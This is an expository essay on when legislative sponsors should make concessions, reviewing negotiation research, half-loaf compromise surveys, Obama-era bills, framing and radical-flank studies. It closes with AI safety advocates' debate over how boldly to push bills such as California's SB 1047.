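Conceding without a promise in return can still work if the other side has just refused a bigger request. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years working with juvenile delinquents. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of delinquents to the zoo for a couple of hours. Half agreed, compared with 17 percent of students who heard only the zoo request. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face effect. Cialdini proposed that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return.

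The effect has held up fairly well. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany and reported in 2021 that people agreed at rates close to the original ones. But a 2012 meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that the technique reliably got people to say yes but did not reliably get them to follow through.

In the original experiment, hearing about the large request without refusing it did little. The researchers described both requests to a third group of students, without first having them turn down the large one, and only 25 percent agreed to the zoo trip. A sponsor who softens her draft before anyone has seen it should therefore expect no such benefit. One who introduces a strong bill, hears an objection and publicly retreats has a better chance, even if nobody has promised her anything. Maroney retreated this way in 2025, and Lamont warmed to the bill,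 but only for a day.

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood made a more ambitious case for conceding first. He proposed a way out of the Cold War arms race called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, then takes a small conciliatory step that the other can verify. It invites the other side to reciprocate but takes the step even without a promise. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side responds firmly and later returns to conciliation. It always keeps enough strength to defend itself.

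Svenn Lindskold and colleagues tested the idea in the 1970s and 1980s with repeated games in which each player is tempted to exploit the other but both do better if they cooperate. Opponents who followed Osgood's rules generally drew more cooperation than opponents who copied the player's last move. Supporters also point to June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries held off. The Soviet Union responded with friendly steps, and within two months the two countries and Britain had signed a test ban treaty. But the Cuban missile crisis had already given both sides a strong reason to negotiate, so it is hard to know how much Kennedy's gesture helped.

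GRIT is preemptive, but it differs from most early concessions in legislation because the steps are small and the conceding side can stop. A sponsor following Osgood would make a minor concession, say publicly what response she hoped for, and wait to see whether it came before offering more. Maroney instead gave up SB 2's discrimination duties within a day.

An explicit trade is safer where trust is low. The Program on Negotiation's *Four Strategies for Making Concessions in Negotiation* recommends contingent concessions, which a negotiator makes only in exchange for something specific, and calls them "nearly risk-free". It also warns that someone who demands something in return for every concession can look selfish and lose trust. An occasional small concession with no conditions may therefore be useful, especially between people who will meet again.

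### From two bargainers to a legislature

Almost all of this evidence comes from negotiations in which two people settle one issue in a single session. Of the 374 results that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, 366 came from laboratories, written scenarios or classroom exercises, and 357 came from one-time encounters.

First offers affect the terms less when there is more than one issue to negotiate, and bills have many provisions. The average effect was 1.17 with one issue, 0.35 with two and 0.71 with three or more. The effect doesn't fall steadily, partly because only five studies had exactly two issues, but the pattern suggests that a modest opening offer weakens the terms less in a complicated bill than in a price negotiation. All the impasse results come from single-issue talks, so it is unknown how much a modest opening reduces the risk of impasse when there are several issues.

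Early concessions are probably less useful when more people are involved. In the auditing experiments, the officer who received the concession was also the person who could reciprocate. In legislation, a trade association that receives a concession can't give the sponsor the governor's signature in return, and a committee chair who wasn't part of that conversation can treat the softened bill as an opening offer. The sponsor may therefore have to concede again to each new person she meets.

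An impasse also has different consequences in a legislature. On eBay, more than half of the negotiations ended without a sale, but a buyer could often try another seller. When a bill fails, the sponsor is left with the status quo, which may be what her opponents wanted. They therefore have less reason than a seller to respond to a concession, and she has more reason than a buyer to worry about provoking a refusal. Some legislators also turn down partial gains for other reasons.

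Bargaining in public could strengthen reactive devaluation, since a politician who praises the other party's concession may have to explain it to supporters. Extreme demands can also change how the public sees a moderate one. A sponsor may give up less by showing opponents respect than by conceding another amendment. *Resolving Ideological Conflicts by Affirming Opponents' Status* reports two experiments on the Affordable Care Act, one during the 2013 government shutdown and one early the next year, in which affirming opponents' status reduced their ideological opposition.

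Professional experience doesn't seem to cancel the effects of concession timing. Sun and colleagues found these effects among experienced auditors and managers. Che Azmi and Voon (2016), in *The Effect of Clients' Auditing Experience*, compared financial officers with and without a background in auditing and found that the background did not change the effect of timing. Preparation may help more. In *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations*, people who thought of a target before the talks were better protected against the shrinking-concession tactic. Experienced lobbyists usually have a target before they negotiate.

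Ambitious openings are also riskier for legislators because they deal with the same people for years. *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All* describes research in which negotiators learned to go first with an extreme offer. Their counterparts were less willing to deal with them again, and in market settings the first movers made lower overall profits because talks took longer and failed more often. If a sponsor pads every bill with provisions she expects to drop, colleagues may stop taking her first drafts seriously.

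## Do lawmakers vote for compromises offered up front?

Some legislators reject bills within their acceptance range, meaning bills they prefer to existing law and so should support. In *Rejecting Compromise*, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong surveyed state legislators and city officials about half-loaf compromises, which give them part of what they want and leave them better off than the status quo. Between 13 and 23 percent turned them down.

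### The gas tax question

In the first of these surveys, described in *Legislative Holdouts*, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge (2014) asked legislators about state gas taxes because a tax rate is a single number that everyone understands. They reminded each legislator of the current tax, asked what rate he or she would choose, and then described a bill exactly halfway between the two. In Arkansas, where the tax was 22 cents a gallon, a legislator who wanted 40 cents saw a bill for 31 cents. The bill did nothing else, so nobody could be voting against some other provision.

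Of about 270 legislators, 28 percent said they would vote no on a half-loaf compromise. The Institute for Policy Research's *Why Do Legislators Reject 'Half-Loaf' Compromises?* gives the later, published figure as 23 percent of 257. Either share matters a great deal in a close vote. If 28 percent of the legislators who prefer a bill to the status quo vote against it, about 69 percent of a chamber has to prefer it for it to get a bare majority. At 23 percent, about 78 senators would have to prefer the bill to produce the 60 votes that end a filibuster.

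Fear of voters was one of the best predictors of a no vote. In the early study, legislators who expected a lot of retribution for compromising were 22 percentage points more likely to reject the bill than those who expected none, though the estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of 13 points. In the book's version, *Legislators Reject Half-Loaf Compromises Because They Fear Voter Retribution* (2020), legislators who believed voters were very likely to punish compromise were 21 percent less likely to vote yes, and the effect was similar among local officials. The researchers could not assign this fear at random, so the link may exist because legislators who dislike compromise are more inclined to think their voters dislike it too.

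The survey covers only legislators who want policy to move further than the bill would. In a fight over a safety law, those are mostly the sponsor's allies, so the survey is better evidence that weakening a bill can lose supporters than that it wins over opponents. It also can't show whether the timing of a concession matters, because the legislators weren't told whether the sponsor had offered the halfway rate up front or conceded it in bargaining.

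Anderson and colleagues' main example is a bill that lost its allies in this way. In 2000 Representative Chris Cannon, a conservative Republican from Utah, proposed to protect the San Rafael Swell, a canyon area about the size of Connecticut. President Clinton's interior secretary had agreed to the plan, which banned oil and gas exploration and closed some trails to off-road vehicles. Some environmental groups wanted full wilderness protection or nothing, and members sympathetic to them offered amendments to strengthen the bill. The bill's defenders voted 212 to 211 to replace one of these with a milder version. After another amendment passed, which banned off-road vehicles from part of the area, Cannon withdrew the bill.

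The Swell then went almost twenty years with far less protection than his bill would have given it. But a 2019 law included wilderness protection, so the groups that held out eventually got much of what they wanted.

### Which voters punish compromise

Legislators have some reason to fear punishment for compromising, but they tend to overestimate the danger. In survey experiments on a representative sample of the public, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong (2020) found in *Voter Punishment Is Rare but Real* that most voters, including most primary voters, reward legislators for compromising. The exception was primary voters who opposed a particular deal that a legislator from their own party supported. They gave her lower approval and were more willing to vote against her.

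About a third of a legislator's primary voters were in this group. They can do damage out of proportion to their numbers, because they may rally behind a challenger or decide their vote on one issue. A legislator who supports many compromises may also anger a different minority each time.

Votes in Congress offer mixed evidence on how much this matters. *Rejecting Compromise* also reports that from 2011 to 2015, House Republicans were more likely to vote against compromise bills if their districts had more support for the Tea Party, a conservative movement hostile to compromise. Fowler and Fu (2026), in *Do Primary Elections Exacerbate Congressional Polarization?*, used about 8 million individual votes in Congress from 1995 to 2022 to compare members before and after their primaries with colleagues from the same party voting on the same bills. Members voted less extremely once their primary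 was over, but the change explained only about 1 percent of the gap between the parties.

Fowler and Fu's result makes it hard to blame primaries for most partisan conflict. It is weaker evidence about compromise, because a member who has just won one primary may already be thinking about the next. Their data also can't include deals that party leaders never brought to a vote.

Privacy seems to help lawmakers compromise. Anderson and colleagues asked some state legislators to imagine negotiating in a private meeting and others to imagine a public one. Those who imagined the private meeting said they were more likely to compromise. A sponsor who announces her concession at a press conference loses that advantage, because anyone who accepts it has to do so in front of the voters most likely to object.

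Trades across issues also have a fair amount of public support. In *Public Support for Cross-Issue Compromises in the U.S.*, Hopkins, Lendway and Sigler (2025) presented 5,250 people with deals that paired a liberal policy with a conservative one. People backed 47 percent of the deals and were more supportive when they gained on the issue they cared about more. Among activists, though, political donors were less supportive than non-donors, and politicians tend to hear more from donors.

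### Why the other party may refuse

An opposition party can lose politically by helping to pass a bill, even one it likes. The political scientist Frances Lee calls bipartisan legislation a "grant of legitimacy" from the minority to the majority. She told Farrell in an interview that a party that wants to regain power must give voters a reason to remove the party that holds it, which is hard to do while the two are working productively together.

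Lee dates the change to 1980, when Republicans unexpectedly won the Senate. Before then, Democratic control of Congress had looked permanent, so Republicans bargained to get some of their preferences into Democratic bills. Since then, either party has had a realistic chance of winning control at the next election. Lee says in Fitch's *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy* that this gives the minority a reason to wait until it can dictate the terms itself. According to Washington Monthly's *Why Does Congress Do So Little* (2017), Lee's data suggest that moderates aren't much more likely than other members to work with the other party. Moving a bill toward the center may therefore do little to win them over.

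Some legislators also prefer the status quo. Harbridge-Yong points out in Vanderbilt University's *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions* (2023) that inaction can benefit conservatives who want smaller government. Opponents of a new safety regulation often benefit from inaction too.

The gas tax survey found no sign of the party motive. The researchers randomly varied whether the bill came from two Democrats, two Republicans or one of each. When the sponsors came from the other party, legislators rated the credit their own party could claim about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, but they were no more likely to vote no. Lee could still be right about Congress, because party leaders may organize refusals and the survey left out pressure from them. A hypothetical state gas tax also matters much less to the next election than a president's most important bill.

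### Does broad support come from concessions?

James Curry and Lee report in an article for the Niskanen Center that roughly 90 percent of laws pass the House with majorities of both parties in favor. They also tracked the majority parties' main goals in Congress from 1985 to 2016. Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules?* reports that only 10 of the 254 goals were clear successes without support from minority-party members and leaders.

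Curry and Lee also recorded how majorities succeeded. Under divided government, 60 percent of the successes came after the majority opened with a strong partisan bill and backed down. In 34 percent, it sought broad support from the outset. When one party controlled Congress and the presidency, the figures were 38 and 46 percent. (Some bills fit more than one category.)

These numbers are shares of the bills that succeeded. They don't include how many bills of each kind failed, so they can't show whether holding concessions back works better than making them first. Backing down could mean either trading a concession for something or getting nothing in return, and some of the bills that sought broad support were ones the minority had never opposed.

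Curry and Lee's interviews suggest another reason small concessions can fail. A Republican staffer told them that it was hard to distinguish what would win over eight Democrats from what would win over thirty, because members "tend to go in groups." If so, a sponsor who weakens a bill slightly to attract a few moderates may get none of them and may have to negotiate with the other party's leaders instead.

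*The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) compared a score for how far each member of Congress's bills got from 1973 to 2016 with the share of those bills' cosponsors who came from the other party. When that share rose by about 19 percentage points, the member's score rose by 6 to 8 percent of the average. The benefit peaked when about half of the cosponsors came from each party.

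The study compares the same legislators at different times, so a general talent for lawmaking can't explain the result. A legislator might still introduce more popular bills in some years, and these would attract more cosponsors and get further. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues suggest that working across party lines removes the provisions the other side dislikes most, but they counted cosponsors and didn't measure changes to the bills.

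They also found that members could attract support without weakening their own bills, since those who cosponsored more of the other party's bills attracted more cosponsors from that party.

### Tax cuts in the stimulus

During President Obama's first two years, Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress. On each of three major bills, they or the White House made some concessions early and traded others for support. Each bill therefore allows a comparison of the two approaches, though the people involved and the size of the concessions also differed.

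| Bill | House | Senate | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus, first votes (early 2009) | 244–188 | 61–37 | 0 in the House, 3 in the Senate |
| Stimulus, final votes (February 2009) | 246–183 | 60–38 | 0 in the House, 3 in the Senate |
| Climate bill (June 2009) | 219–212 | No vote | 8 in the House |
| Health law (Senate, December 2009; House, March 2010) | 219–212 | 60–39 | 0 |

The stimulus was a package of spending and tax cuts meant to pull the economy out of a deep recession. Obama met congressional leaders on January 5, 2009, two weeks before he took office. According to a book excerpt published by the bookseller Powell's, he asked for between $800 billion and $1.3 trillion, including some tax cuts. His team was already suggesting that the tax cuts would total about $300 billion.

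Republicans generally favored tax cuts, but they had promised nothing in return for the ones in the bill. On January 27 Obama went to the Capitol to talk to House Republicans, but before he arrived, their leaders had urged them to oppose the bill. The next day, every Republican who voted opposed it.

The Senate negotiations went differently because Democrats had only 58 seats and needed 60 votes. Three Republicans, Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe of Maine and Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, were willing to say what they wanted in exchange for their votes. Collins worked with Ben Nelson, a Nebraska Democrat, to cut roughly $100 billion from a bill that had grown past $900 billion, with much of the cut coming from aid to states and school construction. Specter got $10 billion for medical research. All three voted for the bill, which would have failed if any of them had refused. The final law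 cost about $787 billion, slightly below the range Obama had given in January.

The early tax cuts changed no votes in the House, while the later concessions secured three senators. The comparison is a little unfair to Obama, because much of the tax relief was his own policy. The largest item was a credit of up to $400 a worker, a smaller version of one he had campaigned on. He would have had reason to include it even if he had been certain the bill would pass. The tax cuts may also have made the bill easier for the three senators to accept, although they still asked for further concessions.

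Obama seems to have expected a better response. Mauldin Economics' *The Obama Memos* describes a dinner where he looked for common ground with conservatives, including on a tax cut for business investment. He considered it a myth that the parties were impossibly divided.

Specter's experience shows why his colleagues might have been reluctant. In April, with polls showing him likely to lose the next Republican primary, he became a Democrat. He said his vote for the stimulus had caused a split with his party.

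### Committee talks and industry deals in health reform

The Affordable Care Act aimed to extend health insurance to tens of millions of people. Max Baucus, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, spent the summer of 2009 negotiating it with two other Democrats and the Republicans Snowe, Charles Grassley and Mike Enzi. Baucus kept his bill's cost down and left out the government-run public option that many Democrats wanted.

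None of the three Republicans had promised to vote for the final bill. In August, Grassley said he would not back even a deal he liked unless many other Republicans joined him, a condition Baucus couldn't meet by changing the text. Snowe voted for the bill in committee, where it passed 14 to 9, but against it on the Senate floor. LegBranch concluded that Republicans had enticed Democrats into drafting a conservative bill while remaining opposed to it.

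The White House and Baucus got clearer returns from industry. In June, drug makers agreed to contribute $80 billion in savings over ten years. In exchange, the White House agreed not to seek deeper cuts, including through government negotiation of Medicare drug prices, which Obama had supported as a candidate. The drug makers then paid for a large advertising campaign for reform. In July, hospitals agreed to accept $155 billion less in government payments over ten years in return for limits on further cuts. They also stood to gain millions of newly insured patients.

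Insurers, who had no comparable deal, gave the U.S. Chamber of Commerce about $86 million to fight the legislation. This is fairly good evidence that the deals neutralized opponents, though insurers also had more to fear from a law that regulated them directly. The final law still expanded coverage, but Medicare could not negotiate drug prices until a 2022 law allowed it.

Democrats completed their Senate majority through deals with members of their own caucus. Joseph Lieberman, an independent, refused to support a public option or a plan to let people buy into Medicare early, so Democrats dropped both. Nelson won changes to the rules on abortion coverage and extra Medicaid money for Nebraska. The New York Review of Books called his deal "embarrassing," and Democrats later removed the special funding, but by then he had provided a vote they needed.

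Baucus's defenders can argue that he was really trying to win over moderate Democrats like Nelson, who could support a party-line bill more comfortably after their party had visibly tried for months to work with Republicans. This is plausible but very hard to test. The talks also used up time. In January 2010, before the House and Senate had agreed on a final version, Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in a special election in Massachusetts.

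Democrats could still finish the law because they hadn't relied entirely on the talks. MetaFilter's *Barack Obama, Post-Partisan, Meets Washington Gridlock* quotes an account of a 2009 memo in which Obama's aides advised him to keep a 51-vote option as a backup. Obama agreed. The option was reconciliation, a budget procedure that a minority can't filibuster. After the Massachusetts election, the House passed the Senate's bill, and Democrats used reconciliation to make the changes the House wanted.

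### Free permits and offshore drilling

The climate bill would have limited greenhouse gas emissions by requiring companies to hold permits for what they emitted. Obama had campaigned on selling all the permits. When Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey published their draft in March 2009, they left open who would pay for permits and who would get them free, which gave them something to bargain with.

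Rick Boucher, a Democrat from a coal district in Virginia, negotiated for electric utilities and coal interests. The resulting bill would have given away about 85 percent of the permits in the early years. Boucher voted for it in committee, where it passed 33 to 25, and again on the House floor. Collin Peterson, who chaired the Agriculture Committee, won better terms for farmers and then supported the bill. The House passed the bill by seven votes, with 44 Democrats opposed, so these deals probably decided the outcome.

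The free permits were closer to a side payment than to dilution. They changed who received the money but not how many tons of emissions the bill allowed. Waxman and Markey did dilute the bill when they lowered its 2020 target from a 20 percent cut in emissions to 17 percent.

In the Senate, John Kerry, a Democrat, worked on a new version with Lieberman and Lindsey Graham, the only Republican in the talks. They hoped to win Republican votes by offering more offshore drilling and support for nuclear power, but the White House offered both first. In his February 2010 budget, Obama proposed $54.5 billion in new loan guarantees for nuclear plants, and on March 31 he announced that he would open new coastal areas to drilling. Daily Kos (2010), quoting Ryan Lizza's article in *The New Yorker*, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had also promised to delay its own carbon rules until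 2011, a promise the three senators had wanted to use in bargaining.

No senator had promised a vote in return for the delay or the drilling and nuclear offers. Eight moderate Democrats had asked for the delay, while the other offers were aimed mainly at conservatives. Grist (2010) endorsed Lizza's comparison of Obama to a parent who hands out dessert before the children agree to eat their spinach. Graham had little left to offer other Republicans.

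Other things went wrong at the same time. *As the World Burns* (Lizza, 2010) describes the three senators visiting the White House on April 20, after seven months of work on the bill. That day, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which made offshore drilling a political liability. Graham left the talks a few days later, publicly objecting to Democratic plans to take up immigration first. The bill never reached a vote in the Senate.

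The New Republic's *The White House could've saved climate change legislation* called the early offers a terrible negotiating tactic but said Obama was hardly the only person to blame. Legal Planet's *The New Yorker on Climate Legislation* (2010) defended him more strongly and argued that only a miracle could have gotten the bill through the Senate. Curry and Lee list the bill among the failures caused by disagreement within the majority party.

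If Legal Planet is right, the early offers wasted bargaining leverage, but Democrats would have failed to pass a law anyway. The House deals show that trades could win votes from reluctant Democrats, but not that Graham could have won over enough Republicans, even if he had still had the drilling and nuclear offers to trade.

### The tax deal of December 2010

Obama's last major bargain of the period was a trade, although he again opened modestly. Tax cuts from the Bush years were about to expire, and he wanted to extend them only for the middle class. According to The New Republic's *Obama and the Bush Tax Cuts*, almost all of his political and economic advisers wanted to start by insisting on that. Obama argued that they should go straight to negotiating a deal, since they had already decided they needed one.

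Obama agreed to extend the Bush tax cuts for the rich as well as the middle class, but only in exchange for measures including a payroll tax cut and longer unemployment benefits. Mother Jones' *Showdown* (2012) quotes an estimate that he gained $238 billion in stimulus, while Republicans got $91 billion in top-bracket tax cuts and $23 billion for their estate tax measure. The deal passed the Senate 81 to 19 and the House 277 to 148.

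Many liberals were furious. Brookings' *A Liberal Realism Lies Behind President Obama's Tax Deal* recounts that they accused the administration of giving up a winning position without a fight. A tougher opening offer might have gotten more. But Republicans had a strong reason to agree, because taxes would have gone up for nearly everyone in January without a new law. Opponents of a safety bill rarely face that kind of deadline.

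## Can framing win the support that concessions are meant to buy?

Each of Obama's bargains changed what a bill would do. A sponsor can instead leave the text alone and draw attention to one consideration in the dispute so that people give it more weight, which political scientists call framing. Opponents of a safety bill often present it as a burden on innovation, while its supporters present it as protection for the public. Both framings leave companies' duties unchanged, so a sponsor who persuades people to see the bill as protection may not have to concede anything.

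*Washington* (Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) retells a case in which framing won the needed support. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington State wanted to stop the Pentagon from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States. He didn't have the votes to win on the danger of the gas, because most senators were relieved that it wasn't coming to their own state. So he argued instead that President Nixon had ignored a resolution requiring him to consult the Senate. Enough senators wanted to defend the Senate's authority that the ban passed, and Magnuson never had to weaken it.

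The story comes from William Riker, a political scientist who collected a dozen such cases. All of them were successes, so they can't show how often the tactic fails.

### When opponents answer back

Dennis Chong and James Druckman published some of the best-known experiments on competing frames in 2007. They asked adults and students about a proposal to limit urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first had other people rate the arguments so that they could compare strong ones with weak ones. The strong arguments about urban growth were that limits would preserve open space and that they would impose economic costs. A weaker one was that voters weren't competent to decide such a complicated question. Participants read arguments from one side, both sides, or neither, and some read the same argument more than once.

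The strength of an argument mattered more than how often people read it. A strong argument moved opinion when nobody answered it, but two strong arguments on opposite sides largely canceled out. A weak argument against a strong one could leave people less favorable to the side that made the weak argument.

Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on political attitudes. Those effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames, and the effects on behavior were negligible. A sponsor who tests her message on people who haven't heard industry's arguments will therefore probably overestimate how much it helps. She also shouldn't assume that people who agree with the message will call their legislators.

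### How rarely the subject changes

In practice, lobbyists seldom change what a dispute is about. Berry and colleagues drew a random sample of organizations that lobby in Washington and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, which they studied through 315 interviews, press coverage and documents. They checked each issue again 18 to 24 months later to see whether a new frame had emerged.

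The framing had changed on only four issues, and on three of those the new frame was added to the old ones. In a debate over taxing internet sales, for instance, ordinary stores added an argument about fair treatment of all sellers to the existing arguments about new taxes and lost revenue. The only complete change concerned a tax on phone bills that phone companies wanted Congress to repeal. As the economy weakened, legislators began to see the tax mainly as $5 billion a year that the government needed. No lobbyist had engineered that change, and it hurt the phone companies.

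Berry and colleagues didn't count how often lobbyists tried to reframe an issue, so 4 in 98 isn't a success rate. Their follow-up was also too short to catch changes that take decades. Still, policy changed at least somewhat on 41 percent of the issues during the four years of research, so a new frame was clearly not the usual route to new policy.

Reframing is difficult partly because both sides watch each other closely and respond. Lobbyists also need legislative staff to trust them, and a lobbyist who keeps returning with a different argument loses credibility. A new name doesn't necessarily help. When the public disliked President George W. Bush's plan for "private" Social Security accounts, the White House started calling them "personal" accounts, but the term never caught on.

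The study provides less evidence about how a sponsor should first present a bill, because most of the issues were already well under way when the interviews began. If frames are as stable as the study suggests, the first presentation could matter a lot. A sponsor who introduces a bill as a modest reporting requirement may struggle to convince people a year later that it addresses an emergency.

### Do people want weaker rules?

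A concession could also win votes indirectly, by making a bill more popular, but only if people prefer the weaker version. American polls on AI provide little evidence that people want less regulation. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 percent of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center reported the same year that 58 percent were more worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI, and 21 percent that it would do too much.

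These questions were about rules in general, so they don't show whether people would prefer a strict bill to a softened one. Polls on specific bills have another problem because their wording is itself a frame. In 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, ran three polls on SB 1047 and found 59 to 70 percent of Californians in favor. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. In its question, the Chamber told people that the bill would create a new regulatory agency and might expose small startups to tens of millions of dollars in fines.

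Experiments that change one provision at a time are more useful. In one published in 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve randomly varied the features of hypothetical global climate agreements shown to participants in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. People preferred cheaper agreements, but also ones with a small penalty for countries that missed their targets. If opinion on safety laws works the same way, a sponsor might make a bill more popular by cutting its cost to ordinary people and less popular by removing its penalties. Sponsors often remove penalties because those are the provisions companies most want removed.

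Very ambitious demands lose support. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) described an animal rights group to about 1,100 people. Some read that the group wanted better conditions on factory farms and less meat eating, and others that it wanted to end all human use of animals for food and other products. On the study's scale, support averaged 4.46 for the moderate demand and 2.53 for the extreme one. But these demands differ much more than most bills differ from their amended versions, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer a safety bill without audits to one with them.

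None of this evidence shows how legislators would vote. Someone who tells a pollster that she wants AI rules may never have heard of the bill in her state and may choose her senator for other reasons, while the companies the bill covers follow every amendment. Even a perfect poll of Connecticut voters wouldn't have let Maroney predict what Lamont would sign. But if polls show that most people already want rules, a sponsor who dilutes her bill is unlikely to gain much public support, so the concession has to win over a pivotal actor or an organized opponent.

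### Can an extreme ally help?

The presence of a more extreme group can also make a bill look reasonable without changing it. In the radical flank effect, such a group changes how much support a moderate one gets. The effect could be positive, if the moderates look sensible by comparison, or negative, if people blame the whole movement for what its most extreme members do.

Extreme protest usually hurts the people who engage in it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, in which people identified less with a movement after reading about its harmful or highly disruptive protests. Simpson and colleagues tested whether extreme protest also hurts moderate allies. They ran two experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and the other on climate change.

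In both experiments, participants first read about a group whose tactics were either peaceful or extreme. The peaceful groups held marches and teach-ins. Of the groups with extreme tactics, the animal rights group poured blood and entrails on streets and meat trucks, and the climate group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Separately, the researchers varied whether the group's demands were moderate or extreme. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

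Extreme tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate one, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights study and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate study, which used a different scale. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations, below the usual benchmark for a small effect. People saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more, regardless of party. But the extreme tactics apparently didn't raise support for the cause itself, since they had no effect on answers to broader questions about animal rights, such as whether people planned to eat less meat.

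A field study found a similar pattern. In November 2022 the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway that circles London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after. They linked greater awareness of Just Stop Oil to greater support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, within two weeks. This is better evidence about real protests than an online experiment, but the researchers had no comparable group that the news hadn't reached.

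Radicals don't consistently raise support for moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about protests. In the British experiment, with 485 participants, the presence of radicals raised support for the moderates. In the American one, with 455, it only lowered support for the radicals. Older studies of real movements are hard to interpret, because a group may turn to extreme tactics after a moderate rival starts winning attention. The radicals would then seem to have caused a success that began before they adopted those tactics.

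### Does a bold demand make a milder one look moderate?

The version of this idea relevant to a sponsor is that a bold but peaceful demand shifts what counts as moderate. Advocates often call this moving the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable at a given time. Unlike anchoring and the door-in-the-face effect, it doesn't require the person who makes the bold demand to retreat from it, and someone else can benefit by asking for less.

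Simpson and colleagues varied demands separately from tactics, so their results allow a fairly direct test. In the climate study, the moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and the extreme demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The table shows how people rated the second group, whose description was the same in every condition.

| First group's tactics and demand | Support for moderate group, animal rights | Support for moderate group, climate | How radical the moderate climate group's aims seemed |
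|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.4 | 23.4 |
| Peaceful, extreme demand | 5.12 | 70.2 | 22.9 |
| Extreme tactics, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.5 | 19.8 |
| Extreme tactics, extreme demand | 5.17 | 72.8 | 18.3 |

An advocate who peacefully asks for a very strict law is closest to the second row. Compared with the first row, the extreme demand barely changed how radical the moderate group's aims seemed, although the popular claim predicts that it would. Support rose slightly in both studies, but the overall effect of demands on support was too small to distinguish from chance. People identified more with the moderate animal rights group when the other group's demand was extreme, but the larger climate study didn't find this.

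A small benefit is still possible, and the experiments could have missed a larger one that builds up over years. But participants read about the two groups back to back, which made them more likely to contrast the groups. With more time in between, they might have been more likely to lump the groups together. Simpson and colleagues also point out that opponents may deliberately portray moderates and radicals as allies.

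The researchers suspect that tactics matter more because people trust what a group does over what it writes about itself. A bill may fall somewhere in between, since a legislator who introduces one has done more than issue a mission statement. But participants in these experiments didn't read about a bill or have to vote on one.

### The argument among AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates disagree about whether to ask for what they really want. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) argues that they should. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit which warns that AI could kill everyone. He complains that many people who share this fear talk to politicians about milder dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they think politicians will accept these more easily. He describes a dinner where the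 boldest claim his fellow guests would make was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend who had helped write it concluded that this advice had been badly wrong, and that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares drew a different lesson. He noted that Republicans such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance were talking about AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a gift to established tech companies. He thinks they had missed the danger of extinction because the bill didn't spell it out. He argues that people who truly expected a catastrophe would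 not ask for annual safety reports, and that politicians notice the mismatch.

Soares accepts that the veto can't settle this, because each of them can explain it. His newer evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the very blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He says they asked about seven national security professionals to comment on it, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it in private would not endorse it publicly. Praising a book is also much less risky for politicians than voting for a law that their donors or constituents oppose.

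One critic who replied to Soares thought a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He asked which opponents would have switched sides because the bill was stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. He also believed the bill as written would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it was far from everything he wanted.

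Soares answered that he had meant a bill built openly around the threat of extinction, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled expecting that such a bill would be less likely to pass, though he said this memory might be hindsight. He hoped it would improve the public debate. He thinks SB 1047 did harm by implying that annual reports could more or less handle the problem, and possibly by turning prominent politicians against regulation. So the two men disagree less about whether such a bill would pass than about whether a modest law is worth having if it misleads people about the danger.

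They also disagree about why politicians have become more receptive. The critic attributed the change almost entirely to more capable AI systems. Soares said congressional staff had been surprisingly open since he began meeting them in summer 2023, and he credited advocates who had spoken bluntly. AI was improving rapidly throughout that period, so neither man's experience can separate the two explanations.

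Other replies criticized the demand itself. One commenter, arguing from the view of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at around 25 percent, didn't want to simply call for AI development to stop, because some ways of stopping it could make things worse. He compared such a call to the one made by Iranian leftists, who demanded an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it. Another thought SB 1047 should have been stronger and clearer if it went ahead at all. He accepted that this wasn't politically feasible but would have preferred no bill to what happened.

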